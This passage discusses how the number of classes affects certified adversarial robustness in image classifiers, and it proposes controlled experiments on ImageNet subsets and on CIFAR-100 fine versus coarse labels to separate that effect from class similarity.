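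Hu and colleagues did not design this as a test of K, and two other factors change with it. The total number of training images rises from about half a million to 1.28 million. That should help the network with 1,000 classes, so the additional classes may lower certified accuracy by more than 8.9 points. The additional classes also make it more likely that each class has a close match. In a random selection of 400 classes, there is only a 40% chance that the class most similar to a given one is also included. The decline therefore reflects both the number of classes and how similar they are.

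### An experiment to separate the factors

An existing 1,000-class network can be tested without retraining on images from ten of its classes, ignoring the other 990 scores. With fewer classes to compare, certified accuracy can only rise or stay the same, and the increase measures how much the extra classes lower it at test time. Training a new network on the ten classes alone would then show how much the extra classes help or hinder learning.

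To measure the effect of K, researchers could repeat this with 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 classes, using the same image size, radius and architecture. One series would keep the number of images per class constant, and another would keep the total number of images constant. Each value of K below 1,000 would need many random selections of classes. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a single selection of ten classes would give a standard error of about two percentage points.

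Testing the effect of class similarity requires a separate comparison at a fixed K, for example between 100 dog breeds and 100 unrelated classes. In every case, the researchers would also have to vary the strength of the robustness training and compare the full range of clean and certified accuracies. Otherwise, they might mistake a different trade-off between clean and certified accuracy for an effect of K.

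A test on CIFAR-100 would take less compute. Its 100 classes come in 20 groups of five related ones, such as five kinds of flower. One network could train on the 100 fine labels and another on the 20 group labels, using the same 50,000 images. For a fair comparison, the first network's prediction would count as correct if it named any class in the right group, and only classes from other groups would count as rivals in its certificate. If the two networks then certified about the same share of images, learning 100 labels instead of 20 would not in itself have reduced certified accuracy, and the lower accuracy on the fine labels would come from the difficulty of telling related classes apart.
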